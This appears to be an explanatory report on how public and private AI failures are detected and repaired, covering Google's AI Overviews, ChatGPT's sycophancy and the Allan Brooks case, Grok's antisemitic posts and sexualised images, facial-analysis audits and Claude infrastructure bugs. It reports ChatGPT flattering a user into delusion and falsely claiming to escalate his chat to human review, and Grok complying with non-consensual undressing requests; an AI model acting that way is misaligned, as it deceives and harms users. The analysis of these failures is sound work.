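# Public and private AI failures: how visibility affects the speed of detection and repair

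## What separates a public AI failure from a private one?

A failure is any behaviour of a deployed AI system that harms someone, misleads the user or departs from what the developer intended. A system is deployed once people start using it outside the developer's own tests. Developers learn of some failures within days because thousands of people see them. Other failures happen in a conversation that only one person reads, or in an automated decision that nobody reads, and the developer may learn of them months later or not at all.

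In May 2024 Google began placing AI Overviews, short answers that a language model composes from web pages, above its search results. Fortune (2024) reported that one of them suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce. Another recommended eating rocks for their minerals. Quartz reported that users were sharing screenshots within about a week. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that Google had given the advice about rocks.

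A year later Allan Brooks, a recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto with no history of mental illness, spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to OpenAI's ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. He had doubts, and asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him every time, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Nolan (2025) recounts in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that he broke free with help from a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini.

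The glue answer was a public failure because a wide audience saw it, first in screenshots and then in the news. Brooks's case was private at first, and Brooks, the only witness, believed what he was reading. Two narrower terms help describe private failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, call a failure invisible when something went wrong and the user gave no overt sign of it. A quiet failure rarely produces a report, however serious it is. The terms overlap, but a failure can be quiet without being invisible. Brooks's requests for a reality check left a plain trace in the chat log, but none of them was a report.

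Harm can also be diffuse, falling on many people who each see only their own case. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No applicant has the means to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the operator eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. Detection delay is the time from a failure's first occurrence until someone able to act recognises it as a pattern. Repair delay is the time from that recognition to a working fix.

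### From failure to repair

The feedback path is the series of steps that leads from a failure to its repair, with each step depending on the one before. Someone notices the failure and attributes it to the system rather than to bad luck or their own mistake. They report it, someone able to act recognises a pattern, and the developer repairs the fault.

The search errors went from detection to a response in about two weeks. People could spot them at a glance. They could easily attribute them to Google because the text appeared on its own results page, and they reported them by posting screenshots. By 30 May, Google had published an explanation and a list of changes.

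Brooks's case was delayed at several stages. He took three weeks to notice that something was wrong, and even then he was unsure what to blame. He felt betrayed by the technology, but he also worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. ChatGPT also told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it could not do. A user who believed this would have had little reason to contact the company himself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later studied the full transcript, found the claim so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether its chatbots had gained this ability.

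Brooks wrote to OpenAI repeatedly, describing the harm and including excerpts from the chat. Nolan reports that, by Adler's account, the support staff sent largely generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to the team responsible for safety. So the failure was reported but not recognised, and users have no control over whether a report is recognised. OpenAI also had classifiers, programs that label text automatically, which could detect without a report that ChatGPT was over-validating him, but Adler says nobody had connected their output to the rest of the safety process. OpenAI replied that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the product's handling of distress.

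The case had stalled until the press reported on it. *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, is dated 8 August 2025, about ten weeks after the chats ended. The detection delay was longer than that, because it is measured from the first conversation of this kind, and Nolan describes another ChatGPT user's delusion from April.

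Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar funnel for incident databases, public collections of reported AI harms. An incident has to be detected, attributed, recorded, disclosed and then captured by the database, and the biases at successive stages multiply. Even if one failure in five made it through each of four stages, only about one in 600 would make it through all four.

### Signals after release

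A developer has roughly six ways of finding out how a released system behaves, and each registers something different:

- Ratings, such as thumbs up or down, register whether the user liked an answer at that moment. Someone whom the answer has wrongly convinced will rate it highly.
- Comparison tests give some users a new version and others the old one, then compare averages. They pick up shifts in whatever the developer chose to measure. They miss failures that both versions share and failures too rare to move an average.
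- Complaints register what a user noticed, blamed on the system and thought worth the trouble of reporting.
- Press coverage and viral posts register striking single examples.
- Lawsuits register serious harm to an identifiable person, and they come late. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, profiled Brooks as a plaintiff against OpenAI some ten months after his conversations.
- Review of the developer's own logs, by staff or by classifiers, requires nothing from the user. It finds only what somebody decided to look for.

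Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's account of the search errors, reports that people who saw the new summaries were more satisfied with their results and stayed longer on the pages they clicked. It also reports that Google's own monitoring found content policy violations in fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an overview. Both claims can be true even if the screenshots of bad answers are genuine, because averages can be good even when some answers are bad. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, is even harder to detect from user ratings, since people often enjoy it. It led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

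Complaints also miss many failures. In the conversations that Potts and Sudhof analysed, users gave no overt sign of a problem in about four failures out of five. Log review can find some of these. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, which complaints could not have shown. Mengesha and colleagues combined this figure with usage data to estimate that in 2025 chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million conversations with US users. They found three distinct individual cases for the same year in the OECD monitor. The gap is partly an artefact, because the estimate applies OpenAI's rates to every other company's chatbot and "failed to discourage" includes many exchanges that would never make the news. But even if the estimate were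 far too high, the recorded cases would still be a tiny fraction of the total.

The weakness of log review is that the developer decides what to publish. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies will be more inclined to release analyses that reflect well on them.

### What makes a failure easy to publicise

The glue answer had nearly everything a failure needs to spread. It fit in one image, and anyone could see that glue does not belong on a pizza. Other people could try the query themselves, the result was funny, and posting it revealed nothing private. Brooks's conversation ran to more than a million words about an invented branch of mathematics. Strangers could not reproduce it by typing in one question, and publishing it meant making a breakdown public. But it was shocking, which is probably why it spread once a newspaper had condensed it.

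Reproducibility also matters because screenshots are easy to forge. Google complained of many faked ones, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant, and urged people to run the search themselves. An outsider can't check a screenshot of someone else's private chat this way. Data also suggest that failures are more visible when users can easily judge the output. Potts and Sudhof found that, among the ten most common subjects in their sample, visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where users can test what they get and tend to have the expertise to object.

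*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021), the closest study of how users expose failures, predates ChatGPT. It uses its title as a term for how ordinary users detect, understand and interrogate problematic machine behaviour in day-to-day use. The 15 cases it examines, from image search to credit cards, follow a common course: someone notices an example and tells others, people propose explanations and test them, and at best the company changes something. Users catch problems this way that professionals miss. One product team spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

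A single instance of some failures is enough to justify repair. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as "gorillas", nobody had to show how often it happened. Other failures can be shown only by comparing many cases. Latanya Sweeney, a professor who found advertisements beside her own name that suggested an arrest record, had to search for many names and compare the results statistically to show discrimination.

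A failure can have the right features and still not attract an audience. In September 2020 a Twitter user noticed that the site's automatic preview of a photograph showed him and cropped out his Black colleague. Thousands of people joined in, testing the preview with pictures of politicians, then swapping the politicians' ties to rule out tie colour, then trying cartoon characters and dogs. Newspapers picked up the story and Twitter promised changes. Twenty months earlier another user had pointed out that the same algorithm had cut off the heads of two women in a picture and kept those of two men, but hardly anyone took it further. The two users had similarly large followings. Shen and colleagues suggest that the race test was easier to copy and vary, and that the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more alert to racism, but they leave the question open.

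Publicity does not depend on proof either. Business owners who suspected the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to advertise filed close to 700 lawsuits and drew wide coverage without ever proving it. Guests of Booking.com showed that a hotel with the lowest possible marks still scored 2.5 out of 10, but few people heard about it. The company later lowered the minimum score to 1. Yelp had a forum where users could discuss their suspicions, while Booking.com users could only write reviews. These comparisons each involve only two cases, and the researchers found all 15 cases by searching news and social media, so they could not have included an audit that nobody heard of.

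Another advantage in the case of Twitter's cropping was that the output appeared in public, on the same site where people were discussing it. The same is true of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, when it replies to users' posts. Anyone reading the thread can see any failure, and nobody has to decide to disclose it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which also talked to people on Twitter, began producing racist and misogynistic messages in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft shut it down.

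In a private chat the only possible witness is the user, who may be the person least able to see the problem. A psychiatrist interviewed in University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* worries most about people who tell no one else what they discuss with a chatbot. When these users find one another, people outside the company can see the pattern. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes a support group for them. Counts of delusional episodes seem to depend a good deal on whether anyone is collecting reports. In October 2025 Nolan cited researchers' estimate of at least 17 reported cases, while *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) attributes a count of almost 300 to the Human Line Project, an organisation that gathers such accounts.

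Journalists also filter incidents, and those that reach the media are likely to be surprising or controversial, as Richards, Benn and Zilka note in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used a language model to extract and classify the negative effects described in English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned any, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination. Cognitive risks, which include mental and emotional harm and over-reliance on AI, appeared in 14.2%, content-safety risks such as sexual deepfakes in 8.3%, existential risks in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%.

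Allaham and colleagues were surprised that cognitive and content-safety risks got so little attention, given how badly they can hurt individuals. The finding is only weak evidence that private harm makes poor news, because the articles include speculation about the future as well as past events, and the period they cover ends before Brooks's story. The language model also classified many categories poorly, so the researchers kept only the six it recognised best. This left out system and operational faults, where an answer about glue would presumably belong.

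### Visibility and severity

None of the features that help a failure spread measures how much harm it does, or even how often it occurs. Google said that practically no one had asked it how many rocks to eat before the screenshots went viral. Severity does make a failure more visible when the harm happens in a distinct event. Mengesha and colleagues count a fatal collision involving a self-driving car that a regulator investigates among the incidents most likely to enter a database. Harm that builds up slowly lacks such an event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists dependency and subtle persuasion among the harms that rarely produce anything to report.

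Not every invisible failure is serious, however. The most common kind in Potts and Sudhof's data is the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves without explaining why, perhaps having lost a minute. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. One of the problem signals they used to judge the answers was giving the user more than they had asked for, which 28% of one model's responses did and which most people wouldn't mind. A count of invisible failures is therefore a poor measure of harm until someone grades them by how much they harmed the user.

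## How quickly and how thoroughly are failures repaired once they spread in public?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it four days later. It is harder to establish how thoroughly OpenAI fixed the problem than how quickly it responded, because a company can correct the example that drew public attention without fixing the cause.

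### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model that ChatGPT used by default. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode. A much fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. Together with press reports it gives this sequence:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI started the rollout.
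- Friday 25 April: The rollout finished, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. A user on X remarked that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025).
- Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April: OpenAI watched early usage and feedback while users posted examples. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe one in which ChatGPT saw potential in a "soggy cereal cafe". On Sunday Altman called the last couple of updates too sycophantic and promised some fixes that day and others that week, as Fortune reported. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives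 before every conversation.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it before paying ones, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*.

A company can change a system prompt for all users at once without retraining the model, so a prompt change is a natural first patch, but its effect is limited. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Decoder (2025), said that training stores a habit such as flattery in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and that instructions alone can't remove the habit. OpenAI said the new prompt had mitigated much of the problem, but the company still replaced the model.

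The cause was how OpenAI had trained the update. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that analyzed the update found its training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked.

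OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations that could delay a release measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI then compared several candidate versions by giving them to a small share of users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily.

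That result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the comparison test judged versions by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the update partly on ratings. A model trained on approval will tend to score well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good.

The warning came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI asks to spend time talking to each new model in a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good numbers rather than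 the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers it the biggest mistake of the episode.

At least some people at OpenAI had noticed the failure before the public did. OpenAI learned from the complaints how widespread the reaction was, and was embarrassed enough to act within a weekend. A proper test might have had the same effect earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

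### What the rollback repaired

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates Altman had complained about. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, gains OpenAI would have lost by going back further. The user who complained on 25 April that the model had been a yes-man "lately" may well have been describing GG, since the newer version had only just come out.

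The rollback removed the latest increase in flattery but kept the earlier one. GPT-5, a less validating default model, came out in August, more than four months after GG. Allan Brooks had his three-week conversation with ChatGPT in May, after the rollback was complete.

OpenAI also promised to change how it approves updates. It would:

- treat behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the comparison tests look good
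- add sycophancy evaluations to the checks before release
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a version early
- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The first statement had also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions, and to offer users a choice of default personalities.

These promises cover the whole class of problem, and GPT-5 suggests that OpenAI did some of the promised work. But some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again, and customers could choose its personality. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

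Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) had already raised this difficulty, citing the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's view that OpenAI was optimising for engagement and that patching one update would not fix the deeper problem. OpenAI answers that people return to ChatGPT because they find it useful. Both explanations can fit the same usage figures, so daily use is weak evidence of whether the flattery has gone. A sycophancy test helps, but someone still has to decide how much flattery is too much, and a company that loses users by reducing it has a reason to be lenient.

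### Three other cases

The table compares the GPT-4o update with three other failures that spread widely. The dates start with the first public examples, because nobody outside the companies knows when each failure first occurred.

| Failure | First public examples | Acknowledgement | First patch | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | 25 April 2025 | 25 April | 27 April (system prompt) | Restored version also too sycophantic; less validating default in August |
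| Google's AI Overviews | May 2024, within about a week of launch | By 30 May | By 30 May | Other false answers, including one in August 2025 |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 8 July 2025 | 11 July (apology) | By 11 July | Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's posts on contested subjects |
| Grok's sexualised images | Late December 2025 | Early January 2026 (warning to users) | 9 January (limit to paying users) | Private chatbot still complied in late January; more images found in June |

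These cases can't give an average response time for AI failures because they include only failures that became famous. Failures that draw no attention leave no dates to compare. Even for famous failures, the measured response time depends on the starting point. Twitter responded quickly after a viral test of its biased photo cropping, but it had neglected a complaint about the problem twenty months before that test.

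#### AI Overviews

Google launched AI Overviews to the general public in the US in the week before 19 May 2024 (9to5Google, 2024). It had run an earlier version as an experiment for a year and had tested the new one on typical queries and a share of search traffic, but it conceded that nothing quite compares with millions of people making novel searches. After screenshots of the failures spread, Google first updated its help pages, and its chief executive defended the product. The head of search later listed the repairs in a post, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

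Google said that it does not fix queries one by one, and the changes it described partly support this. The advice about eating rocks came from a satirical article republished by a geological software company, and the advice about glue came from a discussion forum. Google limited its use of satire and forum advice in general, which would also cover jokes nobody had yet found. It also made nonsensical questions less likely to trigger an overview. This change is broad too, but it withholds the feature from certain questions instead of improving the answers. Such filters would probably do less to prevent another error Platformer described, the claim that only 17 American presidents had been white.

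Later errors do not show whether the repair worked. According to Wikipedia's article on AI Overviews, an overview wrongly described the footballers Joaquín and Ángel Correa as brothers in August 2025, and the feature has invented meanings for nonexistent idioms. The Correa error looks like a mix-up over a shared surname, a problem Google had never claimed to have solved.

#### Grok's antisemitic posts

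On 8 July 2025, a few days after Elon Musk promoted an update to Grok, the chatbot posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on Musk's social network X, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, Musk's company xAI, apologised late on Friday 11 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed outdated code in a recent update, which it said had made Grok susceptible to the posts it was reading, including extremist ones.

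The Decoder doubted this explanation. Musk had said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts", and xAI discloses so little about its training that outsiders cannot check whether the code was the real cause. Records of Grok 4's reasoning also showed the model looking up Musk's posts before answering questions about immigration, abortion or the Middle East. xAI said it would correct this in the model itself. Although the two faults are different, posts on X influenced what Grok wrote in both, so deleting one piece of code was unlikely to fix the whole problem.

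#### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025 Grok gained a feature for altering images, and X users soon discovered that it would undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, according to Computer Weekly. On 2 January the French government called some of the content clearly illegal, as reported in Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Some of the images showed children. At the peak, users were getting Grok to undress people thousands of times an hour in public replies, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

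The failure was highly visible, yet X took longer to deal with it than OpenAI had taken to deal with flattery. Musk first laughed at the images, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that X then warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. This warning put the responsibility on users. By 9 January, X had limited image generation to paying users, according to *X limits Grok AI image generation feature to paid users* (Gilmour, 2026). TechSpot found that this limit applied only to public replies. Free users could still edit images on the desktop site, by holding a finger on a picture in the X app, or in Grok's separate app.

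Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). California's attorney general also began an investigation, and several countries took action against Grok. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from undressing real people in images (The Express Tribune, *Global pressure forces X to restrict Grok over sexualised deepfake images*, 2026). The new block covered public posts by the Grok account, and a separate measure restricted such images in places where they are illegal. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear the next morning.

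Nine Reuters reporters then tested the repair by asking Grok to sexualise clothed photographs of themselves and one another, often adding that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok's public account had largely stopped producing such pictures. In private conversations, however, the chatbot complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) from 14 to 16 January and 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January, a fall that could be due to chance. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots refused every comparable request, so current systems were well able to refuse.

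This is the clearest case of a repair that followed visibility. X mostly fixed the problem where everyone could see it, although the image harms the person in the photograph wherever someone makes it. British law has a similar gap. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for generating illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that form of generation.

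In June the magazine Wired found that Grok was still hosting sexualised images and videos of well-known women. xAI removed the links the magazine had uncovered, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that users had learned to get around the restrictions with veiled descriptions, and that Canada's privacy commissioner saw no evidence yet that the new safeguards worked. As in January, but on a smaller scale, the company removed what a journalist had identified. In November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over the images.

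### Companies named in an audit and companies left out

None of these histories shows what the company would have done without the publicity. Isolating the effect of publicity requires comparing similar companies with the same fault, only some of which have been exposed. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) makes such a comparison, using the aftermath of an earlier study.

That study, *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that label a face as male or female. In May 2017 it ran the services of Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, on a set of faces fairly evenly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three did much worse on women with darker skin than on the group they classified best. Buolamwini and Gebru followed a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw warn the manufacturer before they publish.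 They sent the companies the results privately on 19 December 2017, without identifying any company in the text. The New York Times published the names in February 2018.

On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test. They added Amazon and Kairos, which sold similar programs that *Gender Shades* had not covered. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each program's error rates for its worst and best groups.

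| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. Error rates fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points for women with darker skin, but barely changed for men with lighter skin because they were already low. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those of the three named companies the year before.

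This is good evidence that exposure matters, though it does not come from an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have started out worse and been improving too. Kairos was a small firm, and the publicity had reached it as well, since its founder had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. Naming several competitors at once may also have created more pressure than a scandal about a single company would. IBM had its new version ready when Buolamwini presented the study in February, which suggests that the prospect of publicity was enough to start the work.

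The repeat test also provided a way to check companies' claims about their own repairs. IBM built its own copy of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence, which left out many of the hard cases.

To see how far the improvement extended, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. Amazon had by then had its own public audit, but no public audit had covered Clarifai. On the earlier task of telling men from women, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.10 for Clarifai. Amazon's figure isn't directly comparable with its gap of 31.4 points the year before, because the photographs were different.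 But Clarifai's large gap on the same photographs as Amazon shows that the new test was not simply easier.

Raji and colleagues then had the same programs estimate each celebrity's age. Microsoft's gap was 29.47 points and Amazon's was 29.10, and both programs did worst on women with darker skin. No one had publicised the programs' performance on that task. The researchers suggest that audits may lead companies to improve only on the tasks that were publicly tested.

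The age results are less conclusive than they look. Estimating age is harder for every program, and Amazon's and Clarifai's did only slightly better than chance. Clarifai, which no one had audited, had a gap of only 11.21 points, smaller than those of the two companies that had improved. Without an earlier measurement, we can't tell whether Microsoft and Amazon had neglected age or had tried and failed. Still, fixing a general cause, such as too few photographs of women with darker skin in the training data, should have helped with age too, so a gap of 29 points makes that kind of repair seem unlikely.

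### Narrow patches and general repairs

The evidence that patches are narrow comes mainly from Grok's images and *Saving Face*. In both cases, outsiders tested something close to the famous example and found the fault still there. Removing the links that Wired had found is an even narrower response. The return to GG in the GPT-4o episode could also be evidence of a narrow patch.

Twitter went much further. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the company's own team and independent researchers both confirmed that its cropping algorithm was biased against darker faces, and Twitter then stopped using the algorithm for most previews and showed the whole picture. This also fixed cases that had never become famous, such as the picture in which the algorithm cut off two women's heads. Google's limits on satire and forum advice were broader than the glue answer required, and OpenAI's promised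 checks cover more than flattery.

All these failures were widely publicized, so publicity doesn't explain the difference. How much each company stood to lose from a general repair may explain more. Twitter could drop automatic cropping and lose very little. The companies in *Gender Shades* became more accurate overall by reducing their errors on darker-skinned women, which gave them a better product to sell. OpenAI would have had to give up gains in mathematics and coding to roll its model back further than March, and users liked being flattered. Image editing had brought X more users, a rise that Musk praised while the images were spreading, according to Dupré. With so few cases, this is only a plausible explanation, but it fits the fact that refusing requests to undress people in images was technically easy and still did not happen in private chats.

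Who can repeat the test also matters. The *Gender Shades* test could be repeated a year later and the new results published, so a company gained little by fixing a handful of photographs. Anyone could see whether the public Grok account was still undressing people in images, but testing the private chatbot took nine reporters with their own photographs. Google's claim to have repaired whole groups of queries is harder to check, because outsiders don't know which queries the changes affected or how the old system would have answered them.

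Investigating one failure sometimes uncovers another. While investigating the Grok images, Ofcom found that users who had not proved their age could, under certain conditions, open pornographic posts on X. This fault was not directly connected to the reports that started the inquiry. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that X corrected it immediately after Ofcom raised it. In October 2026, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law over the Grok images.

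## How long do failures last when no single example proves them?

A single bad answer from a language model usually proves very little, because a model that is working properly also gives bad answers. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a poor one the next. Google's advice about glue was obviously wrong, but when a model gets slightly worse at programming, or agrees with users slightly too often, each reply still looks like something a properly working model might have written. Only the frequency of such replies has changed, and users can't see that from their own conversations.

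Three cases from 2025 and 2026 are dated well enough to show how long such failures last. Two are declines in the quality of Claude, Anthropic's model. In the third, a series of ChatGPT users, including Allan Brooks, slid into delusion or distress in 2025.

### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

On 5 August 2025 Anthropic's systems began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a coming version that could take in a million tokens at once. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

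Two more bugs had appeared in the meantime. From 25 August, a misconfiguration on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained syntax errors. Anthropic introduced the third bug on 25 or 26 August, when it deployed new code for choosing tokens.

Claude draws each token from only the most probable candidates, enough of them to make up 99% or more of the total probability. To find these candidates quickly, Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. A workaround that Anthropic had installed in December 2024 for a related problem had been hiding the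 fault. In August its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

This third bug was very hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The result depended on unrelated things, such as which operations ran just before or after and whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. An engineer who reran a user's failed prompt could easily have got a good answer.

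Some users complained about Claude's answers in early August, soon after the first bug appeared. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, once the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The Decoder reported that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. In Anthropic's defence, a popular product always has some customers who think it is getting worse. The bug misrouted fewer than one request in a hundred, so some of the early complaints may have had nothing to do with it.

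The complaints also contradicted one another, because customers using the same model had very different experiences. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages would probably go there too, so bad answers clustered in certain conversations. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The error was rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' cloud services. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and affected fewer than 0.0004% on Google's. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of a "confusing mix of reports" that pointed to no single cause.

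Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The share of misrouted requests was also too small to move an average much. Even if every misrouted request in early August had failed completely, the success rate over all Sonnet 4 traffic would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Anthropic also wasn't running its quality tests continuously on the servers that customers used, where a routing error would show up. It has since promised to do so.

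Privacy rules that most users would presumably want slowed the diagnosis further. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its internal controls limit how and when engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. So the engineers could not simply go through recent chats looking for broken answers. A user who submits feedback gives them access to the conversation as well as the complaint, which probably makes one such report more useful than many angry posts.

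Anthropic also had no clear way to match complaints to its recent changes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the server change made that day.

The company reversed the misconfiguration on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, though the last rollouts continued until 18 September. It withdrew the new token code from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there too as a precaution. For the routing error, detection took about three weeks, and the first fix took about one week after that.

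One screenshot of Thai script in the middle of an English sentence proves that something is broken. The bug that produced these stray characters lasted eight days, while the routing error lasted 30. The comparison is not quite fair, since the stray characters first appeared at about the time Anthropic opened its investigation, so engineers were soon looking for faults anyway. Still, Anthropic easily added a check for unexpected characters to its release process, whereas a check for answers that are a little worse than they should be is much harder to write.

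Better testing might have shortened the delay without any help from users. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers run when they change code. But in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

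### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

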